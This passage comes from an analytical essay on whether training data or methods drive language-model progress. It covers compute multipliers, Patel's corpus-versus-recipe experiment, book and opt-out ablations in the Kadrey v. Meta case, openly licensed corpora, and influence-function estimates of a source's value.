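Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on such relationships in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* itself reports that the relationship is sometimes unpredictable, and that a lower loss doesn't always bring better performance. This unpredictability is a bigger problem for forecasting a model's abilities than for Betker's claim, because two designs can share an irregular curve. Still, the formula that fitted Mayilvahanan and colleagues'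 tests may not hold for every task that customers care about.

### The same destination at different prices

The image experiments compare models that already fit their data well, and the text experiments compare models at equal loss. Neither comparison includes the cost of training the models to that point. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, the data determines the curve relating abilities to loss, the loss determines a model's position on that curve, and the design determines the cost of reaching that position.

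Because architecture hardly affects the curve, Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise builders to choose an architecture for its efficiency and to choose data with the final use in mind. This advice is sensible, but it assumes efficiency is valuable, so it can't support the view that only the dataset has commercial value.

Their own experiments also show how easy it is to overlook failures. They tried two common optimizers, Adam and AdamW, and the models using Adam generally did not converge in their set-up. They left those models out of the analysis and reported that optimization settings had a negligible effect on the curve. That is true of the runs that converged, but a firm whose training run fails has no model to sell, however good its dataset is.

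The training method can occasionally change how well a given loss translates into correct answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a method that starts with few layers and adds more during training, which changed this relationship markedly. Most builders use conventional methods, so the dataset may matter most in practice, but that could change if someone finds a better method.

### Different photographs, nearly the same model

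If two architectures can learn the same thing from one dataset, perhaps two models can also do so when only their training data differs. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this with celebrity photographs in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They removed duplicates, made two groups with no photograph in common, and trained a separate U-Net on each. They repeated this with groups of different sizes and started both networks from the same noise each time.

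With up to 100 photographs in each group, the two networks reproduced their own training images, so their outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, they learned almost the same function from completely different photographs, and generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled photographs in either group.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the networks' success with 100,000 photographs partly to the architecture. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100,000 should be far too few. The networks must have built-in tendencies that suit photographs. To see those tendencies more clearly, the researchers trained networks on artificial images better suited to a different approach, and the networks still partly used their usual one.

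Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with both U-Nets and transformers, on pictures of faces, churches, bedrooms and other subjects up to 64 pixels across. With 30,000 faces in each group, models trained on different groups produced pictures more like each other than like the nearest training photograph. Much of this agreement followed from two simple statistics: the average image and the covariance, or how pairs of pixels vary together. Two large random samples from one collection have nearly the same average and covariance. Separately trained models therefore agree on broad features, such as the outline of a face, with relatively few photographs, but need many more to agree on fine details.

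An image generator may produce almost the same picture even without any of a given artist's work in its training data. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, built image generators out of many separately trained parts. To remove an artist's influence, they switched off every part trained on that artist's work, then generated the picture again from the same noise.

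One generator was trained on 1,336 artworks, and the closest match to its picture was a fifteenth-century painting possibly by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's work from the training set changed the picture significantly. Another generator was trained on 50,000 artworks, and the closest match to its picture was by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work made little difference. Across 24 generators and training sets of up to 162,770 images, removals had less effect as the training set grew, whether the researchers removed single images, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. As an exception, large commercial models produce near-copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million.

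These findings complicate the argument of content owners who rely on Betker. They support the idea that the distribution of the data shapes a model, but they also suggest that many other photographs could replace any particular one. If a different set of 100,000 faces would produce nearly the same model, the owner of the original set would have to compete with whoever owns the alternative.

However, that competitor's photographs would have to follow the same patterns. Kadkhodaie and colleagues took both of their groups from one collection of celebrity portraits, whereas a medical publisher's journals and a newspaper's archive differ in subject, vocabulary and style. When Wang and colleagues sorted images into two groups with different averages or different amounts of variation, the resulting models agreed much less. An owner whose material has no close equivalent is therefore in a stronger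 position than one of many owners with similar collections, even if both supply the same number of examples.

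## How much of the improvement in models came from better data?

Language models have improved enormously since 2019, and according to the second premise, most of the gain came from better data. The experiments on convergence can't test this because they don't account for how much compute it takes to reach a given quality. A cleaner corpus and a faster-learning network both reduce that amount, so researchers compare them by how much compute each one saves.

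### The compute multiplier

Suppose a builder needs 8 × 10^20 FLOP to train a model that answers 60% of a set of test questions correctly. After filtering the training data more carefully, the builder reaches the same score with 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The filtered data has a compute multiplier of 4, because the model reaches the same score with a quarter of the compute. If the first run cost $40 million, the second costs about $10 million. Researchers find the multiplier of a new architecture or optimizer in the same way, by changing the design and keeping the data the same.

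A multiplier from a small, cheap run may not hold in a large one. As compute grows, a model's loss usually follows a curve of the form

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is compute and *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove. *A* sets the height of the curve, and *α* sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. If two designs differ only in *A*, the better one has the same multiplier at every scale, namely the ratio of the old *A* to the new one, raised to the power 1/*α*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an *α* of 0.093 for a transformer. At that value, a design that cuts the removable part of the loss by 5% has a multiplier of about 1.7.

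If two designs differ in *α*, their curves diverge and the multiplier depends on the size of the run. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its weights for each token, might have a multiplier of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Anyone who tested it only in small runs would think it offered little benefit.

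Early evidence suggested that architecture has little effect on how fast models improve with more data. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues measured how loss falls as the training set grows. The curve had the same slope for two different recurrent networks, which read text in order, and for two different optimizers. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Theorists mostly attributed the slope to properties of the data. If they were right, the data would determine how fast models improve with scale, whatever the architecture.

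### Counting data as an algorithm

The best-known estimate of overall progress combines gains from data and design. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold reduction over the period. They called all of this "algorithmic progress", whether it came from a cleaner corpus or a better network. Ho has since written that most of it might be progress in data quality.

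The total is also uncertain, because the builders with the most compute tended to use the best methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in historical records. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's correction for this, which suggests that progress may have been ten times smaller.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that Meta's Llama models needed five or eight times less compute each year for the same result, depending on the method of calculation. Meta made few changes to the Llama architecture in those years, so data probably accounts for much of this gain. The paper warns, however, that compute spent on distillation or generating synthetic data may distort such comparisons.

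Millidge argued for counting data separately partly by comparing models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, have almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but perform far better, and Millidge thought that matching their performance with data like Llama 2's would take vastly more compute. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on carefully prepared text, and they did unusually well for their size. Millidge also argued that a model as large as GPT-4 would be much worse if it were trained on GPT-3's data, even an enlarged version. No company released such a model, so people credited GPT-4's improvement to scale.

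The Qwen3 comparison makes it plausible that data matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so a Qwen3 model also used far more compute than a Llama 2 model of the same size. The newer data closely matches the tests, and Millidge thinks that Llama 2 probably still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. A multiplier based on the tested skills would therefore overstate the improvement in everything else, though customers presumably care more about the tested skills.

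Millidge proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with the same amount of compute, to see whether the change in design or the change in data made more difference, and bet that the data would.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel's team published a larger version of this experiment on 8 September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one openly published recipe, meaning an architecture with its optimizer and settings. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a trained classifier.

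The team trained combinations of these at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between the number of weights and the amount of text. Each corpus has its own loss, so they couldn't compare the models by loss and instead used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks mostly made up of multiple-choice questions.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | What stayed fixed | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
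|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Recipe | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Recipe | Corpus | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | Neither | 1.57 | About 15 |

All the runs also used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same passage length. By this measure, better data saved more than three times as much compute as better recipes did. This result is the strongest direct evidence for the second premise.

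If the two gains in the table were independent, changing both should give a multiplier of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7), rather than 15. Measurement error doesn't seem to explain the gap, since even the low ends of the team's error ranges for the separate gains multiply to about 26, while the high end for the joint gain is about 20. However, the team expects the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than these ranges suggest, because they could try only a limited number of settings.

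The gains from the new corpus and the new recipe seem to overlap. If both separate figures start from the 2019 pairing, the new corpus cuts compute by a factor of 12, and adding the new recipe cuts it by a further factor of 1.25, for a total of 15. In the other order, the recipe cuts compute by a factor of 3.7, and the corpus then adds a factor of about 4. Averaging over both orders, which is Shapley's method, attributes a factor of about 7 to the data and just over 2 to the recipe. The data still contributes much more, and a builder who already had the 2025 corpus would save only about a fifth of the compute by adopting the 2025 recipe.

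Patel's team nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They gave each corpus and each recipe a fixed number of points, and the sum of the two accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. The gains in score can be mostly independent even though the compute savings overlap, because the sum describes scores at a single budget, while a multiplier converts scores into compute.

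Suppose the new corpus adds 6 points, the new recipe adds 2, and the two together add 8. We measure how much compute each change saves by shrinking the compute budget until the extra points are gone. Suppose a tenfold cut removes 5.6 points with the new corpus alone, 3.5 with the new recipe alone and 6.8 with both. The multipliers are then about 12, 3.7 and 15. The savings overlap, even though the points add up exactly, because the fully updated model loses points faster as its budget shrinks. The 88% figure also comes from one run per combination at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and it averages over all seven years, while the joint multiplier compares only the first year with the last.

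### Better data from the same web pages

Most of the corpora in Patel's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The gain therefore came mainly from researchers who worked out how to extract clean text from those pages and which pages to discard. A publisher's articles could have appeared unchanged in both a poor corpus and a good one. If credit follows improvement, most of it belongs to the researchers who did the filtering, and they released their corpora for free.

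One corpus in the experiment, the Pile, relied more on variety than on filtering. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, and commercial owners would recognise much of this material as valuable. It did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel's team think this is because most OLMES questions are in ordinary English, and patents and parliamentary debates do little to help a model answer them. They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, where OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would run out. The result shows that a corpus can contain more expert writing and still have a lower multiplier if the test measures something else. It is little evidence of what legal opinions are worth to a model for lawyers.

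The experiment did not cover new material from private archives, text commissioned from experts, or synthetic data. Filtering can't keep giving gains of this size forever, because it works on a limited stock of pages. If filtering stops helping, new material could become more valuable, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

### The transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2012 to 2023, and found that one change of architecture accounted for most of the improvement. They took a transformer with only 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Most parts made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its inputs) had a multiplier of 1.17, and a newer way of representing word order had a multiplier of 1.44. Changing the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%. Replacing an older optimizer,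 SGD, with AdamW had a multiplier of 1.87.

These gains also overlapped. When the researchers reversed four innovations together, the multiplier was 1.33, rather than the 3.43 expected from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports that, at about 10^15 FLOP, all the changes tested made training 7.9 times as compute-efficient as it was with the LSTM, the recurrent network that many language models used before the transformer. The paper multiplies this by published estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The total is about 76, far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

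Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's. This goes against the pattern Hestness and colleagues had reported, and means the transformer's advantage grows with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a 2023 budget, switching from LSTM to transformer gives a factor of 352. A better balance between a model's size and its data gives a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360, although the paper's abstract gives a higher total of 6,930.

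The figure of 352 is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every tenfold increase in compute. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But the figure would have to be far too high for the transformer to count as a minor innovation.

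The factor of 3.7 for balancing network size and data is hard to credit to either data or architecture. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised builders with more compute to spend most of it on a larger network. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network, at roughly 20 tokens for each weight. Gundlach and colleagues count this as progress in algorithms, which is reasonable because it is knowledge about how to train, but applying it means using more data.

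The two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. Patel's comparison starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it excludes the largest architectural gain. His team also found the best balance of weights and text for every combination, which excludes the gain from balancing. These two gains account for nearly nine-tenths, on a logarithmic scale, of the total that Gundlach and colleagues calculate. The remaining factor of 2.6 is not far from the 3.7 that Patel's team found for recipes.

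How much credit architecture deserves depends on which older architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens as compute budgets grow. Relative to ordinary transformers, their advantage stays at about twofold, so the yearly improvement is zero.

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every developer can now use it for free. It may have contributed more to progress than any dataset, but no company can earn extra profit from access to it because competitors have it too. The same lack of exclusivity keeps companies from earning extra profit from access to UltraFineWeb, which anyone can download. Neither experiment can measure the advantage a company gets from a private corpus or a secret method.

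### Making large runs possible

A compute multiplier compares two ways of reaching the same result, so it can't measure the value of making a previously impossible result possible. Patel's team raise this objection to their own figures. Training tends to break down as networks and computer clusters grow. The adjustments to the weights may become enormous or shrink to nothing, or the chips may run out of memory. Much research on models has gone into preventing these failures. A change might save no compute in a small run, giving it a multiplier of 1, but let a builder use a thousand times more compute without a breakdown. The recipe-by-corpus experiment would record no gain from that change.

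Both teams ran into the problem even at small scale. Training with Patel's version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with the SGD optimizer when processing more than 128 examples at a time. They also note that some techniques with modest multipliers make training much more reliable, and that FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of the transformer on a chip, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

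Careful filtering may also matter less in large models. A large network can absorb a lot of bad text and still learn from the rest, while a small one has little capacity to spare. Strict filtering can even do harm, because it leaves less text, which the builder must then repeat in training. For these reasons, Patel's team suggest that the data multiplier could shrink as models grow.

The best evidence on whether a good corpus keeps its advantage as compute increases comes from Li and colleagues (2024), who compared corpora at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, or 10 to 1,000 times the most compute used in Patel's experiment. Gundlach and colleagues report that the best corpus in that comparison had a multiplier of about 10, although most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another. This suggests that the advantage doesn't disappear quickly. But the largest commercial runs use more than 1,000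 times as much compute as Li's largest, and no public experiment has compared corpora at that scale.

### What the records of 809 models show

Released models offer a check at larger scales, although companies did not build them as controlled experiments. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding set of exam questions, to its training compute, its release period and its developer.

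Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. In the data studied, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew roughly 5,000-fold, while progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Efficiency mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold.

At first sight this leaves little room for data at the frontier, but the calculation of compute already includes it. Mertens and colleagues estimate a model's training compute as

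*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. A builder can't raise compute 5,000-fold in a sensible way without far more text. If weights and tokens grow in step, each has to increase about 71-fold. Some of what the study credits to scale is therefore an effect of having more data. It supports the claim that builders need text in bulk, but it lends no support to the second premise, which is about better text.

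Mertens and colleagues' results don't separate data quality from other factors. Their term "secret sauce" covers a developer's good datasets, fine-tuning methods, help from stronger models and engineering skill. By their estimate, Microsoft got 60.5 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on textbook-style text, probably account for much of its lead, which would fit Millidge's argument. But efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for the developer and the release period, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. If one secret dataset explained a company's success, its models would presumably vary less, unless it used that dataset for only some of them.

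### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well its models predict text after pretraining. Companies normally keep such figures private. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor "on a very large corpus of data". That is close to Betker's view, although Pachocki is describing the source of a model's abilities and doesn't say which corpus is best.

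The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own computer code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that models typically gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

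The trend alone doesn't identify the cause. Raschka points out that the chart shows dates, not training compute, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's methods improved or its training runs simply became larger. The choice of test text also complicates the comparison, because a model trained on a mixture with more code will probably predict code better, even if it gets no better at anything else. Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions about how much code to include.

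*gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to the post, and when it fixed the problem it could apply two years of research at once and use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. This seems plausible, but it is a guess from public remarks. If it is right, data, methods and compute all improved within a few months, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

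The measurements are also open to some doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss without any change in ability. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

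### Gains after pretraining

The older part of OpenAI's curve may be more useful for judging the second premise. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's products improved greatly in that time, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

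Open-weight models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same loss. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. About half of recent progress among these models seems to come from something that pretraining loss doesn't measure. That loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

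Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate data from method. In a common version, the model attempts problems with answers that a program can check, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct one. The problems and checking programs are data in the ordinary sense, since the model learns from them, but the model produces the worked solutions itself. The method also depends on earlier training, because the algorithm has nothing to strengthen if the model never solves a problem. Millidge credits better pretraining, and the data behind it, with producing models that succeed often enough to learn. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models brought as much improvement as using about ten times the pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. Nobody has worked out how much of that gain came from the problems and how much from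 the algorithm.

If the problems deserve most of the credit, the second premise holds, but for a different kind of data than the Authors Guild had in mind. AI companies commission such problems from specialists and build practice versions of websites and software for their models to work in. Newspapers and novels help build the pretrained model that this stage starts from. Their owners can fairly say that the later gains depend on that model, but the text was already in use before those gains began.

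## What one source adds to a model

The third premise in the case for data is that a builder cannot remove or replace the data without losing what makes the model valuable. Researchers can test the part about removal directly with an ablation, in which they train one model with a source and another without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. The difference is the source's marginal contribution to whatever the tests measure.

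When a researcher removes a source from the training data, the result depends partly on whether other text replaces it. A model trained without a replacement loses the source and also has less text to learn from. If the researcher replaces the source, the model loses only whatever made it better than its substitute. Replacement is closer to the choice a company actually faces, because a company that can't get one publisher's books will train on something else.

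The result depends even more on how much the researcher removes. Published tests range from a single book to everything without an open licence.

### One book

The best-known figure for how much a single work adds to a model comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. An expert witness for Meta said that one book changed a model's benchmark performance by "less than 0.06%", and called the change no different from noise. Vincent, who writes about the value of data, discussed the figure in an April 2025 post.

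Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites a declaration by Dr. Ungar, an expert witness for Meta, to support the broader point that any one book makes a "negligible contribution to model performance". The AI researcher Lucas Beyer objected to how people were using the 0.06% figure. Vincent reports that Beyer thought it hard to interpret without knowing the model's size, the length of training, the exact tests, and how much scores vary between experiments.

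Two training runs on identical data get slightly different scores, because a network starts with random weights and usually sees its examples in random order. On a test with 14,000 questions, a difference of 0.06 percentage points is about eight questions, and two such runs could easily differ by more than that.

The 0.06-point figure is therefore better read as a limit on what the test could detect than as an estimate of what a book is worth. The average book must add far less, because at 0.06 points each, fewer than 1,700 books would take a model from zero to a perfect score, and Meta had downloaded millions.

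In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the writers' lawyers argued in a footnote that the low "marginal value" of individual books was irrelevant because publishers can license many books together. They did not offer a measurement of their own.

A book probably makes more difference to a model's answers about that book than to its other answers. Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj gave leading language models passages from thousands of books and asked them to fill in a missing character's name. The models did better on books in Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used for its early Llama models, and the advantage was larger for less popular books. Sag (2025), a law professor, called these claims "stunning" and disputed them in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*.

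Even if Jia and Nagaraj are right, their test measures only how well a model recalls a particular book. Reviews, summaries and quotations name the characters of a famous novel, so a model can learn them without the novel itself. An obscure novel may be the only source of its characters' names. But few people pay for a chatbot to ask about obscure novels, so such a novel can improve a model's recall and still add very little revenue.

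### Every website that opts out

Many websites now use a file to ask AI companies not to collect their pages. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues measured what a builder loses by obeying all of these requests. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, and called the difference in performance the "data compliance gap".

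The gap was close to zero for general knowledge. The experiment removed every objecting site at once, so removing only one would normally cause an even smaller loss. A general-interest publisher is therefore unlikely to prove its value by withdrawing, because the facts in its articles usually appear on many other pages, some of which will still be in the corpus.

In biomedicine, however, leaving out major publishers lowered the models' performance, presumably because a detailed experimental result may appear in one journal and hardly anywhere else. Fan and colleagues also tried adding restricted material to models already trained on permitted text. They suggest that a developer could train a general model on open data and add copyrighted sources later for specialist work. A medical publisher could then sell access to its journals, but to fewer customers than if every model needed them from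 the start.

These were small models. A larger one can store rarer facts, so it might lose more when sites opt out. The gap could also widen as more sites do so, since each withdrawal leaves fewer pages that repeat the same information.

### A whole library

Meta tested the effect of a much larger source, and the Kadrey lawsuit made the results public. According to a Business Insider article reposted by the blog newscontroller (2025), Meta's researchers replaced part of Llama's training data with books from LibGen, a shadow library, and retrained the model. One version got science and technology books as well as fiction, and another got only fiction. Scores rose by 4.5% to 6% on one benchmark and by up to 5.5% on another.

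The gains on the first benchmark are 75 to 100 times the limit Meta's expert gave for a single book, though the comparison is rough because the tests and models may differ. The LibGen books replaced other text, so the gains can't come simply from training on more words; on these tests, the books were better training data than the text they replaced.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives some reasons why novels help a model answer benchmark questions. Books are "long but consistent", as one of Meta's experts put it, which helps a model learn to keep track of a long text. They are also generally better written than web pages. A Meta employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

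Both sides in the lawsuit had conflicting aims. Meta wanted each book to be worth almost nothing, but it also had to justify copying whole books, and the judge accepted that justification because models improve with more high-quality text. The authors, who wanted their books to be valuable, were also trying to show that Meta had no need to pirate them. They pointed out that Meta had built "non-LibGen" models, and wrote that the copying had only made its models "marginally better relative to some of its competitors". A small lead can be worth a lot of money in a competitive market, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that a model needed the books.

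Norwegian publishers raised the same question about a language with far less text. In late 2023, their organisations wrote to the government asking for compensation if language models trained on their material. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), a study from the Norwegian project Mímir, compared models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve performance across a varied set of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make the models worse.

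Meta found that training on fiction helped, while the Norwegian researchers found that it hurt. The two studies used different languages, tests and other training text, any of which could explain the disagreement. Whatever the reason, "books" is too broad a category for a fair payment scheme. If a Norwegian scheme paid for measured improvement on the Norwegian tests, novelists might get nothing while newspapers and non-fiction publishers shared the money. A test of how well the models write stories could easily reverse that order.

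### Only openly licensed work

The largest removal takes out everything that lacks an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the work. Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated the cost of rewriting 64 training datasets, were among the researchers who tried this. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes their corpus of 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. They used it to train two 7-billion-weight Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

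The Comma models performed about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, such as the early Llama models of similar size. They tended to do better on exam questions and computer code, and worse on tests of common sense. This fits the contents of the corpus, which has plenty of research papers, public documents and code but less of the casual writing that fills the web. If the corpus does explain these results, the most important text it lacked was the blogs and hobby pages that people had put online for free, rather than professional publishing.

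This can be reconciled with the Kadrey ruling from the same month, in which a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that a model trained only on public-domain books would "presumably, all else equal, lag significantly behind" one that also had copyrighted books. The judge was reasoning that models improve with more text, while the Comma comparison kept the amount of text equal. The judge was also considering whether models could write books that compete with human authors' work, and cited evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at long pieces of writing. Standard benchmarks of knowledge and code barely measure those abilities.

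Quantity is the bigger problem for anyone hoping to build a leading model from openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* has so far shown that such text can match an equal amount of ordinary web text as training data, but not that there is enough of it. Its 8 terabytes come to about 2 trillion tokens, at roughly four characters per token, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. The paper calls for more investment in collecting open text.

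An experiment on images had a similar result. In 2023 Gokaslan and colleagues trained a family of image generators, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million pictures licensed under Creative Commons, a standard set of open licences. When people compared the results, the largest model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, which had a far larger training set. But most of the pictures had no usable captions, so the researchers used another model to write them, and that model had been trained partly on unlicensed images from the web. The photographers whose work trained the captioning model therefore contributed to CommonCanvas, even though none of their pictures needed to be in its dataset.

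### How contributions near zero add up

A model can lose almost nothing when any one book disappears and still depend heavily on books, or on text in general. The reason is that each additional text helps less than the one before. When Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to balance text against network size, they described the effect of text with a curve of the form

*L* = *E* + *B* / *D*^*β*

This is the earlier curve for compute, with the number of tokens, *D*, in place of compute. The estimate of *β*, which sets how quickly the loss falls as *D* grows, is about 0.28.

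If a builder with 36 trillion tokens removes some of them without replacing them, the part of the loss that more text could eliminate rises by the amounts in the table. A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens.

| Text removed | Rise in removable loss |
|---|---|
| One book | 0.0000001% |
| Half the corpus | 21% |
| All but 2 trillion tokens | 125% |
| 99% of the corpus | 263% |

The corpus contains about 277 million book-sized pieces. Removing 99% of them together raises the removable loss by 263%, but the increases from removing each piece separately add up to only 28%. The separate figures are too low because, in each case, all the other pieces are still there to make up for the missing one.

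The formula treats all text as interchangeable, which it isn't, so these figures don't estimate what any real owner contributes. They do show that Meta's expert and the Authors Guild could both be right, because one book can add no measurable value to a model that would be useless with no writing to train on.

The relevant figure depends on how many owners would act together. Vincent argues that the 0.06% figure is relevant only if every author acts alone. If everyone who had ever written anything cooperated perfectly, they could together claim 100% of the model's performance. Neither case is realistic, so Vincent would measure the contributions of industries, companies and interest groups. Experiments cannot determine the right group size, because it depends on which owners can organise.

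Meta argued that deals with newspapers and with Reddit, the discussion site, did not show the value of trade books. A large newspaper owns decades of articles and can license them in one contract, while licensing the same amount of text from trade books might take thousands of negotiations. Meta also mentioned differences in the writing itself, such as the newspapers' timely facts and Reddit's varied conversations. But much of the contrast is about who owns the text, since a company that held the rights to every novel could also license them in one contract.

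### Estimating contributions without retraining

Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every source in its corpus, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the results. Some people hope to base royalties on these estimates.

Influence functions use calculus to estimate what would happen if a training example counted for slightly less. For each example, one can calculate a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that example would change if each weight moved a little. If a training example and a test question have similar gradients, a change that helps with one also helps with the other, so removing the example should make the model worse at the question. The estimate is

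change in loss on the question ≈ (1/*n*) × *q* · *H*^(−1) *g*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *g* the gradient for the example and *q* the gradient for the question. *H* is a table that describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. It corrects for the fact that some weights can shift a long way with little effect while others can't.

*H* has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that makes 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use approximations. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion weights, which shows that the calculation is possible at a large scale, but not that the results are accurate.

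In 2019, Koh and colleagues compared influence-function estimates with the measured effects of removing groups of training examples, using models much smaller than today's generative models. The estimates correlated well with the true effects, but their sizes were often badly wrong. An influence function might therefore rank ten publishers in roughly the right order and still be useless for deciding how much to pay each one.

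Adding up the estimates for a group's members also repeats the mistake in the example of the 277 million pieces, because it ignores how much worse each loss is when the other members are also gone.

Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence functions describe how an already trained neural network would shift if we nudged it away from an example, not how a new network trained without that example would behave. A network trained without one newspaper could learn the same fact from another, so an estimate based on the existing network may give the first newspaper too much credit.

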